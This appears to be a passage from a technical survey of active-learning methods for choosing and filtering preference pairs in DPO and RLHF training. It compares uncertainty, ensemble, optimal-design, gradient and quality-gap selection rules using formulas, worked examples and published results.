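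Their hybrid baseline makes the same change, choosing near-ties from the prompts with the highest entropy. It first keeps twice as many prompts as it will label. The appendix also attributes this setting to the original paper, but Muldrew and colleagues kept 16 times as many for summaries and 31 times as many for reviews.

If the code matches the appendix, these results test uncertainty sampling with a DPO model, not the largest-margin rule. Xu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics problems (WebInstruct). In each of four rounds, GPT-5 labelled 300 pairs with access to the correct answers. The training loss was the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen response. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after the last round.

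| Policy | Problems | Before training | Random | Near-ties | Near-ties with entropy | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B | MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
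| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Choosing near-ties beat random choice by 2.3 points on average, but by only about half a point when WebInstruct is excluded. WebInstruct has only 156 test problems, so the 7-point lead there with Qwen3-4B amounts to about 11 problems. In each WebInstruct round, each selection also included 300 of only 500 prompts, so the random and near-tie selections must have overlapped a lot.

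The first round gives another reason for caution. Training starts from the reference model, so all implicit margins should be zero at first and choosing by margin should be arbitrary. Yet after that round, choosing near-ties already beat random choice by 1.4 points on average, and by 3.6 points for Qwen3-4B on WebInstruct. Unless the implementation differs from the description, this average lead, which is more than half the final one, must be noise or a side effect of how the code breaks ties. The most convincing result is for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, where near-ties led by 2.7 to 4.4 points in each later round on a test set of 1,319 problems.

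Xu and colleagues' method did best in all six comparisons, though mostly for reasons other than how it chooses which pairs to label. It samples eight responses per prompt and treats the most common answer as correct. GPT-5 checks some of the resulting pairs, while others, where the responses largely agree, go into training unchecked. The policy also writes new problems for itself. When the researchers removed the unchecked pairs and the new problems, Llama3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 43.6% to 36.4%, slightly below the near-tie baseline. Its scores on MATH and WebInstruct fell to 12.0% and 13.5%, close to those of the simpler rules.

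Part of their method does look for confident mistakes, but it uses a signal other than the implicit margin. Among problems where the sampled answers mostly agreed, it selects those whose internal representations are furthest from those of problems with verified correct preferences. In the last round with Llama3-8B, the labeller found errors in 83% of the samples selected this way on GSM8K, 87% on MATH and 84% on WebInstruct. The final model got about 85% of the MATH and WebInstruct test problems wrong, so the high error rates on those two datasets are weaker evidence that the selection worked. On GSM8K it got only 56% wrong, so distance from the verified problems seems to have helped identify answers that were consistent but incorrect.

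## Which other measures of uncertainty can choose comparisons?

A single margin doesn't show how much new labels would change it. Suppose a developer estimates that labellers are evenly split on two pairs. The first estimate rests on evidence worth 100 labels, and the second on evidence worth two. If eight of ten new labels for each pair favour response A, simple Bayesian updating moves the first estimate from 50% to 53% and the second from 50% to 75%. To choose the second pair over the first, the developer needs a measure of uncertainty other than the margin.

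### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately, for example from different random starting points. The models should agree where the labels settle the answer and may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is an estimate of model uncertainty. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) turns this idea into an acquisition rule. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, apply it to preference pairs. If $K$ models give response A the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the score is

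$$U=h\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k h(p_k),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy $h$ is 1 bit when labellers are evenly split and zero when the label is certain. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the next label. The second measures the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right, which is label noise. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, or how much we expect to learn from the label about which model is right.

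In this invented example, four models judge two pairs.

| Pair | Probabilities for A | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Medical advice | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

All four models give even odds on the poems, so a label there would not help tell the models apart. On the medical pair, a label for A would be nine times as likely under the first two models as under the others. A developer with only one of these models would see 90% confidence on the medical pair and skip it under uncertainty sampling. The largest-margin rule would choose it, but would give the same priority to a pair on which all four models were 90% confident in A, where the mutual information is zero.

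When the models disagree only slightly, the score in natural-log units is approximately

$$U\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $p$ is the mean probability and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is the variance of the margin across the ensemble. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the one from Fisher information, and uncertainty sampling uses it alone. The variance is what a single margin cannot supply.

Training several large models takes a lot of computation. An approximation that takes less is to run one model several times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mehta and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the predictions vary across such runs.

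The formula doesn't require an explicit reward model, so a developer could also apply it to several DPO policies with the same reference model. But before training, every implicit margin is zero, so the mutual information would be zero for every pair. Explicit reward models with randomly initialised output layers would normally disagree from the start. Policies with the same starting point might also learn the same mistakes, and their agreement would then understate the uncertainty. Training each policy on a different random sample of the labels could help, though every policy would still have to score every candidate response.

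### BAL-PM and redundant pairs

BALD scores each pair as if its label would arrive before the developer chose the next one. In practice, developers send labellers whole batches. If the models in an ensemble disagree about one pair of answers to a medical question, they probably disagree about other pairs for the same question. All these pairs can receive high scores, although one label might settle most of the disagreement.

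Melo and colleagues found that BALD batches repeated prompts when drawn from a set of human-labelled Reddit summaries, where about 93,000 pairs covered only about 14,000 prompts. Only around 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Scoring whole batches jointly would avoid the repetition, but there are too many possible batches for this to be practical. They also suspect that approximate Bayesian methods give biased uncertainty estimates for language models.

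Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that spreads the labels over different kinds of prompts. It selects the pair with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\lambda\Big[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbours, in a space where similar prompts lie close together. The count $n(x)$ is the number of already selected prompts within that distance, $d$ is the dimension of the space, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. Isolated prompts score higher, and a prompt's score falls whenever the method selects one of its neighbours. Within a batch, only the counts $n(x)$ need updating.

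The extra term estimates the entropy of the selected prompts, whereas Muldrew and colleagues' entropy rule measures how much one policy's responses to a single prompt vary.

BAL-PM uses a separate preference model instead of DPO's implicit reward. A frozen language model converts each prompt and response into a vector, and an ensemble of small networks predicts preferences from the vectors. Because each network has only a few million parameters and the vectors are computed only once, Melo and colleagues could use language models with up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU. The networks are nonlinear, so the method doesn't assume a linear reward. However, it is supported by experiments, not by a bound on the number of labels it needs.

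BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out Reddit pairs. It needed 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Log-likelihood depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking, so it would penalise overconfidence. BALD alone did no better than random choice on Reddit, in line with an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, though it helped on news. BAL-PM also beat three versions of BALD that add randomness to the selection. It still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

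These are among the clearest savings from any acquisition rule for preferences, and people provided the labels. But the experiments measured how well the preference model predicted choices, and Melo and colleagues leave the effect on a trained policy to later work. They also warn that the entropy term might favour nonsensical prompts if those prompts lie far apart in the vector space.

### Optimal design for DPO

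D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues used for explicit reward models, estimates uncertainty from one model and its labelled pairs. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt it to DPO. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta)$. The features $\phi$ come from the last layer of the network and stay fixed, while training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The implicit margin of pair $i$ is then

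$$m_i=\beta\big(\varphi_i^\top\theta-b_i\big)$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $b_i$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The rule selects the pair with the highest value of

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\beta^2\,\varphi_i^\top H^{-1}\varphi_i$$

The matrix $H$ is the sum of the information from the pairs selected so far and a small constant term that makes it invertible. The quantity $\beta^2\varphi_i^\top H^{-1}\varphi_i$ estimates the variance of the margin, so the score has the same form as the ensemble approximation but needs only one policy.

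Suppose one pair has a preference probability of 0.95 and a margin with a standard error of 1.5. Its score is $0.0475\times2.25=0.107$. A near-tie with a standard error of 0.4 scores $0.25\times0.16=0.04$, so the confident pair goes to the labeller first.

The rule also avoids redundant pairs. If several pairs have identical features and preference probabilities and each starts with a score of 1, labelling one lowers the others' scores to 1/2, and labelling a second lowers them to 1/3. The rule would therefore choose an unrelated pair with a score of 0.4 as the third to label.

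Kveton and colleagues present two algorithms. ADPO collects labels as it goes and retrains the policy to update the probabilities. To limit computation in their experiments, they retrain only when the number of labels has doubled, so a run with 1,000 labels needs about ten rounds of training instead of 1,000. They also consider only 256 random candidates for each selection. ADPO+ starts with a fully labelled dataset and chooses a subset to train on, which saves computation rather than labels.

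They prove that the largest error in any pair's margin shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels, so halving the error bound takes four times as many labels. If no margin is off by more than 0.4, no preference probability is off by more than 0.1.

The proof requires a log-linear policy, bounded features and sufficiently diverse pairs. Log-linearity is a strong assumption because ordinary DPO training also changes the layers that produce the features. Kveton and colleagues report good results with both log-linear policies and full language models.

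*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji et al., 2025) presents a different method, also called ADPO, and reports that it matches ordinary DPO with about half as many labels.

### Gradients in ActiveDPO

Some designs leave out the preference probability and score only the uncertainty of the margin. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) does this with features from an encoder, in a method known as APO whose theory, according to *ActiveDPO*, assumes a linear reward. *ActiveDPO* replaces these features with the gradient of DPO's implicit reward:

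$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\hat r(x,y_1)-\nabla_\theta\hat r(x,y_2)$$

The vector $g$ is beta times the gradient difference in the DPO update. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected, so a pair scores highly if its label would change the policy in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. Gradients can differ even when every margin is zero, so the score can also choose the first batch.

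Under the theory behind the score, each estimated margin differs from the true margin by at most a constant times the score, plus a small term, with high probability. In principle, this bound gives the confidence interval that Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs.

The proof allows nonlinear rewards, but it assumes bounded rewards, Bradley-Terry labels and an extremely wide, fully connected network. Language models use transformers instead, and *ActiveDPO* acknowledges that one step remains unproved for them, namely that their trained predictions behave like a Gaussian process, a kind of random function. For now, the score is therefore better suited to ranking pairs than to calculating reliable intervals.

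Storing full gradients is a practical obstacle because each contains one number per parameter, or about 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number. ActiveDPO reduces this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, so 3,000 pairs take up about 100 megabytes. Smaller projections gave worse results, and larger ones brought no gain. Computing each gradient still requires a backward pass through the model, whereas a margin needs only forward passes.

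The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each rule selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO generally produced policies with higher average rewards than random choice, APO or Muldrew and colleagues' rule, although the differences were sometimes small.

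Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama-2. With Llama-2, it had a good first round on both tasks and then fell behind. *ActiveDPO* explains that as the implicit reward improves, fewer mistakes remain among the pairs with large margins. This explanation agrees with the average-weight calculation.

The test has some weaknesses. Public reward models, trained on human choices, supplied the labels and also scored the final policies on 100 prompts per task. The comparison with APO was not fully controlled, because APO kept its original responses while the other methods generated new ones in every round.

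Response length also affected the gradients. Scaling all the gradient vectors to the same magnitude improved results on the question-answering task but made little difference on summaries. The correction may be useful, but the reason for it is unclear because the paper links longer responses to smaller gradients in one passage and to larger gradients in another.

*ActiveDPO* also argues against BAL-PM's approach of choosing data with a separate model. It fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then trained each with DPO on three preference datasets separately. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other. A selection rule that ignores the current policy would have chosen the same data for both.

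### The Sharpe-ratio rule

Belakaria and colleagues consider the update that each possible label would cause. If $v$ is the gradient difference in DPO's update, the size of the update is $\beta(1-p)\lVert v\rVert$ when the labeller chooses A and $\beta p\lVert v\rVert$ when they choose B. They borrow the Sharpe ratio from finance, where it compares an investment's average return with its risk. Here it is the average size of the update divided by the standard deviation of that size, so a high value indicates that the update should be large whichever response wins.

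Their rule has two versions. SHARP treats the two labels as equally likely, while W-SHARP uses the implicit preference probability. In both cases, $\lVert v\rVert$ appears in the average and in the standard deviation, and cancels. Belakaria and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the rule then needs no backward passes. Written in terms of $p$, the scores simplify to

$$\text{SHARP}=\frac{1}{|2p-1|},\qquad \text{W-SHARP}=\frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p-1|}$$

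| Preference probability | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.60 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.48 |

The SHARP and W-SHARP scores both fall steadily as the probability moves away from one half, so both rank pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Selecting the highest scores means selecting the smallest margins. Any difference between SHARP and W-SHARP in an experiment must come from something other than the ranking, such as random variation or the handling of ties.

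The rule therefore has the same weaknesses as uncertainty sampling, such as giving two identical responses the top score. It also has no term that discourages redundant pairs. Belakaria and colleagues want to avoid comparing a sensible response with gibberish, but before training, even those pairs get an infinite score.

They tested the rule with models including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using less than 18% of the available training pairs. The win rate against the datasets' preferred responses was up to 5% higher than the baseline's. Like Xu and colleagues' results on mathematics and physics, this suggests that near-ties can be good training pairs for DPO. It does not show that the Sharpe ratio measures anything beyond the margin. The rule does not assume that the reward is linear or correctly specified, but its derivation does not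 guarantee a better policy.

### A criterion for the final policy

An error in a margin matters only if it affects what the policy does. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* accounts for this with the criterion $\mathrm{tr}(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger})$. Han and colleagues derive it by showing that, near the best policy, the loss in the RLHF objective is roughly a squared error in the parameters, weighted by the matrix $I$. After $n$ labels, the remaining error has a covariance of roughly $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}/n$. Combining these two results gives their bound.

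A simple example shows how this differs from D-optimal design. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and an error in the first costs nine times as much as an equal error in the second. Each label informs one parameter, and a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first. The criterion is then

$$\frac{9}{s}+\frac{1}{1-s}$$

An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the first parameter and gives 16, so it needs 20% fewer labels for the same expected performance. D-optimal design would maximise $s(1-s)$, which gives the even split, because it does not account for how much each parameter matters to the policy.

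The ideal choice of pairs depends on the best policy, which is unknown before training, so Han and colleagues calculate the criterion at the reference model instead. They prove that this substitute is within a factor $C$ of the true value for every choice of pairs. The pairs that minimize the substitute therefore have a true criterion at most $C^2$ times the minimum. $C$ depends on how far the best policy is from the reference model, so the guarantee weakens when training needs to change the policy a lot.

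The calculation gives each candidate pair a probability, and the developer uses these probabilities to sample the batch. The whole batch can go to labellers at once, which suits large annotation projects, but the method does not use early labels to improve later choices.

In simulations with a known true reward, Han and colleagues compared the reference-model version with the ideal design, uniform sampling and a rule that favours responses the reference model is likely to write. The reference-model version did almost as well as the ideal. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and favouring likely responses did poorly even with more data. Another test, with GPT-2 Large, used 175 film-review prompts with eight responses each and one labelled pair per prompt. Choosing that pair by the criterion gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than choosing two arbitrary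 responses.

The criterion uses gradients of DPO's implicit reward and allows nonlinear policies. Its bounds do not account for the errors that Gopalan and colleagues found when the policy cannot represent the true reward.

### The methods compared

The studies use different models and measures of success, so comparing their gains does not reliably rank the methods. Oh and colleagues' result for a margin-based rule does not settle whether a better estimate of uncertainty would beat random choice with newer models. Some methods also use uncertainty for a different purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, uses it to look for pairs with a large predicted quality gap.

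| Method | Reward used | Assumption behind the theory | Main cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | Separate preference model in Melo and colleagues' tests | Bradley-Terry labels; reward can be nonlinear | Several models | No gain over random choice on Reddit, some on news |
| BAL-PM | Separate preference model | Bradley-Terry labels; reward can be nonlinear | Stored vectors and several small networks | 33% and 68% fewer labels than random choice |
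| Kveton and colleagues' ADPO | Implicit | Log-linear policy with fixed features | Repeated training and matrix calculations | Good results with log-linear policies and language models |
| ActiveDPO | Implicit | Very wide, fully connected network; reward can be nonlinear | A gradient for every response | Generally higher rewards than random choice and the largest-margin rule |
| SHARP and W-SHARP | Implicit | No performance guarantee | Forward passes only | Win rate up to 5% above the baseline; same order as uncertainty sampling |
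| Han and colleagues' criterion | Implicit, with gradients at the reference model | Policy can represent the true reward; can be nonlinear | Gradients or features, then an optimisation over all pairs | Better than arbitrary pairs; no language-model test against a margin rule |

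## Do pairs with a large quality gap make better training data?

A developer can choose a pair because its label would be informative, or because the labelled pair would train the policy well. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer the same response in one pair, and 60% do in another. The label on the first pair is easy to predict, so it provides little information. But it is a more reliable training example, because it favours the less popular response only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for the second pair.

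The net weight of DPO's updates towards A is $q-p$, the share of labellers who prefer A minus the policy's probability for A. Before training, $p$ is one half, so the net weight is 0.45 for the clear pair and 0.10 for the close one. If the gradient differences are equally large, a label on the clear pair moves the policy, on average, 4.5 times as far towards A as a label on the close pair. This advantage shrinks as training raises $p$ towards $q$.

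### Choosing among the responses of 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested both reasons with the same prompts. Thirty open-weight language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A selection rule then picked two responses to each prompt. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average became the chosen one.

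The rules used an explicit reward model, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. After every 64 prompts, the researchers retrained the small networks on the labels collected so far. The ensemble gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how much the networks disagree. For two responses, let $g=r_1-r_2$ be the predicted quality gap and $w=c(s_1+s_2)$ the combined uncertainty, where $c$ is a constant. The probability that the first response is preferred lies between $\sigma(g-w)$ and $\sigma(g+w)$.

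A rule called InfoMax selects the pair with the widest range, $\sigma(g+w)-\sigma(g-w)$. DeltaUCB, one of the paper's two new rules, selects the pair with the highest upper end, $\sigma(g+w)$.

| Pair | Gap $g$ | Uncertainty $w$ | Range of probability | InfoMax score | DeltaUCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 0 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| A good and a poor answer | 3 | 1 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
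| A good and an unpredictable answer | 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

InfoMax selects the third pair and DeltaUCB the second. At equal uncertainty, InfoMax favours near-ties and DeltaUCB favours large gaps.

The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random reward for every response from the range $r\pm cs$ and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the lowest. The older method, double Thompson sampling, picks the highest both times, so it usually pairs two strong responses. MaxMinLCB also selects strong responses, but does so by comparing their worst-case probabilities of winning.

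Three simpler rules choose pairs without the ensemble. One picks two responses at random. UltraFeedback's original rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst, which takes a lot of compute.

The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on each resulting dataset, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. They tested the DPO policies on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward models on RewardBench 2. The table shows improvements over the model before this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the judge's average scores for the selected responses.

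| Rule | Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
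| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty alone, produced reward models at least as good as random choice did, but much worse policies. The two large-gap rules improved the policy more than two and a half times as much as random choice did. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better policies than random choice did with 60,000. Selection reduced the data needed for reward models by much less, since they took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of training on the full original dataset.

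Better chosen responses did not guarantee better training data. Double Thompson sampling found better chosen responses than DRTS, but its rejected responses were nearly as good as its chosen ones, and the policy improved less than a fifth as much as it did with DRTS. InfoMax is a less clean comparison because it often selected small, older models whose quality was hard to predict, so its chosen responses were worse as well as closer in quality to the rejected ones.

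The result for policies is fairly robust. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, but its average gain on the other three benchmarks was still 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random choice. With three further sets of prompts, both large-gap rules again improved the policy at least about twice as much as random choice did.

The advantage for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, reward-model gains averaged +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as random choice in the main experiment. The policy gains also fell, to +0.114 and +0.101, but stayed well above random choice. Tuning may explain part of the drop. The researchers chose the settings of the ensemble-based rules by their benchmark results, which tends to inflate the main figures, while random choice had no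 such settings to tune.

The advantage of DRTS over random choice also depends on the training loss. With DPO, DRTS improved the policy by 0.081 more than random choice did. The difference was only 0.035 with IPO, which gives the margin a finite target (0.158 against 0.123), and 0.015 with SimPO, a DPO variant that uses length-normalised log-probabilities without a reference model (0.181 against 0.166). Much of the benefit of large quality gaps therefore seems to depend on how DPO learns from close pairs.

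### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

The large-gap rules follow the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes it as the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for preference training than how good either response is. A developer can then create pairs without a labeller by taking one response from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, and assuming the large model's response is better.

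The paper tested this with a baseline called DeltaQwen, which always prefers a response from Qwen3-32B to one from Qwen3-0.6B. It produced the best DPO policy, with a gain of 0.137, but the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100 against 0.278 for random choice. With IPO and SimPO, its policies were worse than those from random pairs. The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of diversity, since every pair compares the same two models. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the larger model's style, which would help little in judging responses from other models.

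DeltaQwen calls into question whether active learning should pay to label clear pairs at all. If a calibrated reward model is 95% confident in its predicted winner for each of 100 pairs, labelling them all will correct about five predictions. The developer could instead use the predicted winners, accept about five wrong labels and spend the money elsewhere. But predictions are not always a good substitute for labels. In early experiments, the researchers replaced the judge's scores with those of a leading explicit reward model, and the resulting policies were significantly worse, even though that reward model scored higher than the judge on RewardBench 2.

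### Why the result may not hold for implicit margins

*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an explicit reward model to compare responses from 30 models. Muldrew and colleagues' rule uses the policy's implicit margin to compare the policy's own responses. Both favour pairs with large differences, but the first method's success doesn't predict the second's, for three reasons.

A single policy's responses probably vary much less in quality than responses from many models. The researchers reran DRTS with smaller groups of source models. The policy gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.090 with five of the largest and five of the smallest. The rule needs weak responses as well as strong ones, and a good policy may rarely write a weak one.

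Another is that the chosen responses often come from models much larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, so training can teach the policy to write answers it would rarely produce itself. Pairs of on-policy responses mostly teach it to prefer some of the answers it already produces over others.

A large implicit margin does not necessarily mean a large quality gap. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* starts from a model already trained to judge responses, while the implicit reward measures only how DPO has changed the policy. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit margins with those of an explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Many pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones.

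### Selecting from pairs that already have labels

Other studies start with a labelled dataset and select which pairs to train on. This reduces computation rather than labelling, but it shows more directly which pairs train a policy well. Because the pairs are labelled, the developer also knows the sign of the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. A large margin means that the scoring model's ranking is confident, and the sign shows whether that ranking matches the label. Before labelling, pairs with large positive and large negative margins can't be told apart, because both have the same high preference certainty.

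Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on pairs with small implicit reward margins. They argue that DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently. They computed margins using a DPO-trained version of Llama-3-8B and the fine-tuned model it started from, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and trained other models on them. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, in per cent, for Tulu 3 8B policies trained with DPO.

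| Dataset | Lowest margins, 10% | Random, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the pairs with the lowest margins gave better results than training on randomly chosen pairs on all four datasets, by 1.1 points on average. Each difference is small for a test with 805 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four datasets agree. For explicit reward models, the same selection method beat random choice by about 2.5 points on average on RewardBench, though training on the full dataset did slightly better.

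Qi and colleagues also tested the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which they describe as favouring pairs that have a large policy margin and on which the reward model is fairly certain. In their DPO tests, its average win rate was 17.2%, below the 18.1% for random choice.

Deng and colleagues conclude the opposite and recommend pairs with large positive margins. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and used the trained model to compute implicit margins for the whole dataset. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. The table shows the percentage win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

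| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Most positive implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Most positive explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Both kinds of margin combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

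On all three datasets, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit reward margins worked far worse than training on randomly chosen pairs. Pairs with margins near zero did slightly worse than random. Pairs with the most positive margins helped with dialogue and general instructions but lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries by 16 points. Selecting pairs by explicit reward margin helped with summaries but not with HH-RLHF dialogue.

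The combined method, BeeS, was the only one to do well on every dataset. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is correct, then multiplies the odds. Two probabilities of 0.8, each equal to odds of 4 to 1, combine into odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. A probability of 0.9 from one source and 0.1 from the other combine into 0.5, so a pair needs support from both to score highly. The probabilities are rough because the method clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it linearly instead of fitting it to observed choices.

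Larger policies gave similar results. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Selecting pairs by implicit margin alone raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 7 points over random choice for both models. The gain was smaller when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on its own responses, which is the case closest to labelling on-policy responses. There, selecting by margin beat random choice by only 2.2 points (33.7% against 31.5%), and choosing pairs with similar responses did slightly better, at 35.0%.

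BeeS also worked in iterative DPO with an explicit reward model picking the pairs. After three rounds, the instruction-tuned model's win rate was 48.5% when it trained on 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round, compared with 44.5% when it trained on all of them. Selecting pairs with large margins can therefore help when a policy trains on its own responses, at least if an explicit reward model supplies part of the signal.

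### Mislabelled pairs

Wrong labels may explain why the two recommendations differ. A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the label. Training on the pair corrects the model if the label is right, but teaches it a mistake if the label is wrong. Which is more likely depends on how accurate the model and the labels are. Suppose the model identifies the better response 95% of the time on confident pairs, labellers accidentally reverse 10% of labels, and the two kinds of error are independent. About two thirds of the labels that contradict the model are then wrong. If labellers reverse only 1%, the share falls to 16%. If they reverse 10% but the model is right only 80% of the time, it is 31%.

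DPO does not filter out bad labels. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the training loss fell as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, so the policy learned the bad preferences just as easily. They say this may be why earlier work selected pairs by absolute margin, but object that the two groups have opposite effects on the policy. Their objection is strongest for fixed datasets with noisy labels. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 label each selected pair afresh, so when a label contradicted the policy, it may more often have been the policy that was wrong.

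Mislabelling also makes Qi and colleagues' success harder to explain. They assume in their gradient argument that negative margins are rare, but they sort pairs by signed margin and select the most negative first. The implicit rewards that Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues tested ranked roughly a quarter to a third of familiar pairs wrongly. If Qi and colleagues' scoring model contradicted more than 10% of the labels, every pair they selected had a negative margin, and their method selected pairs where the model most strongly disagreed with the label instead of near-ties. They do not report how many selected pairs had negative margins.

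One of their own results suggests that the pairs with the lowest margins include many bad ones. A reward model trained on the 5% of SHP pairs with the lowest margins was 62.8% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a model trained on the lowest 10% of Skywork, fewer than 8,000 pairs, was 75.9% accurate.

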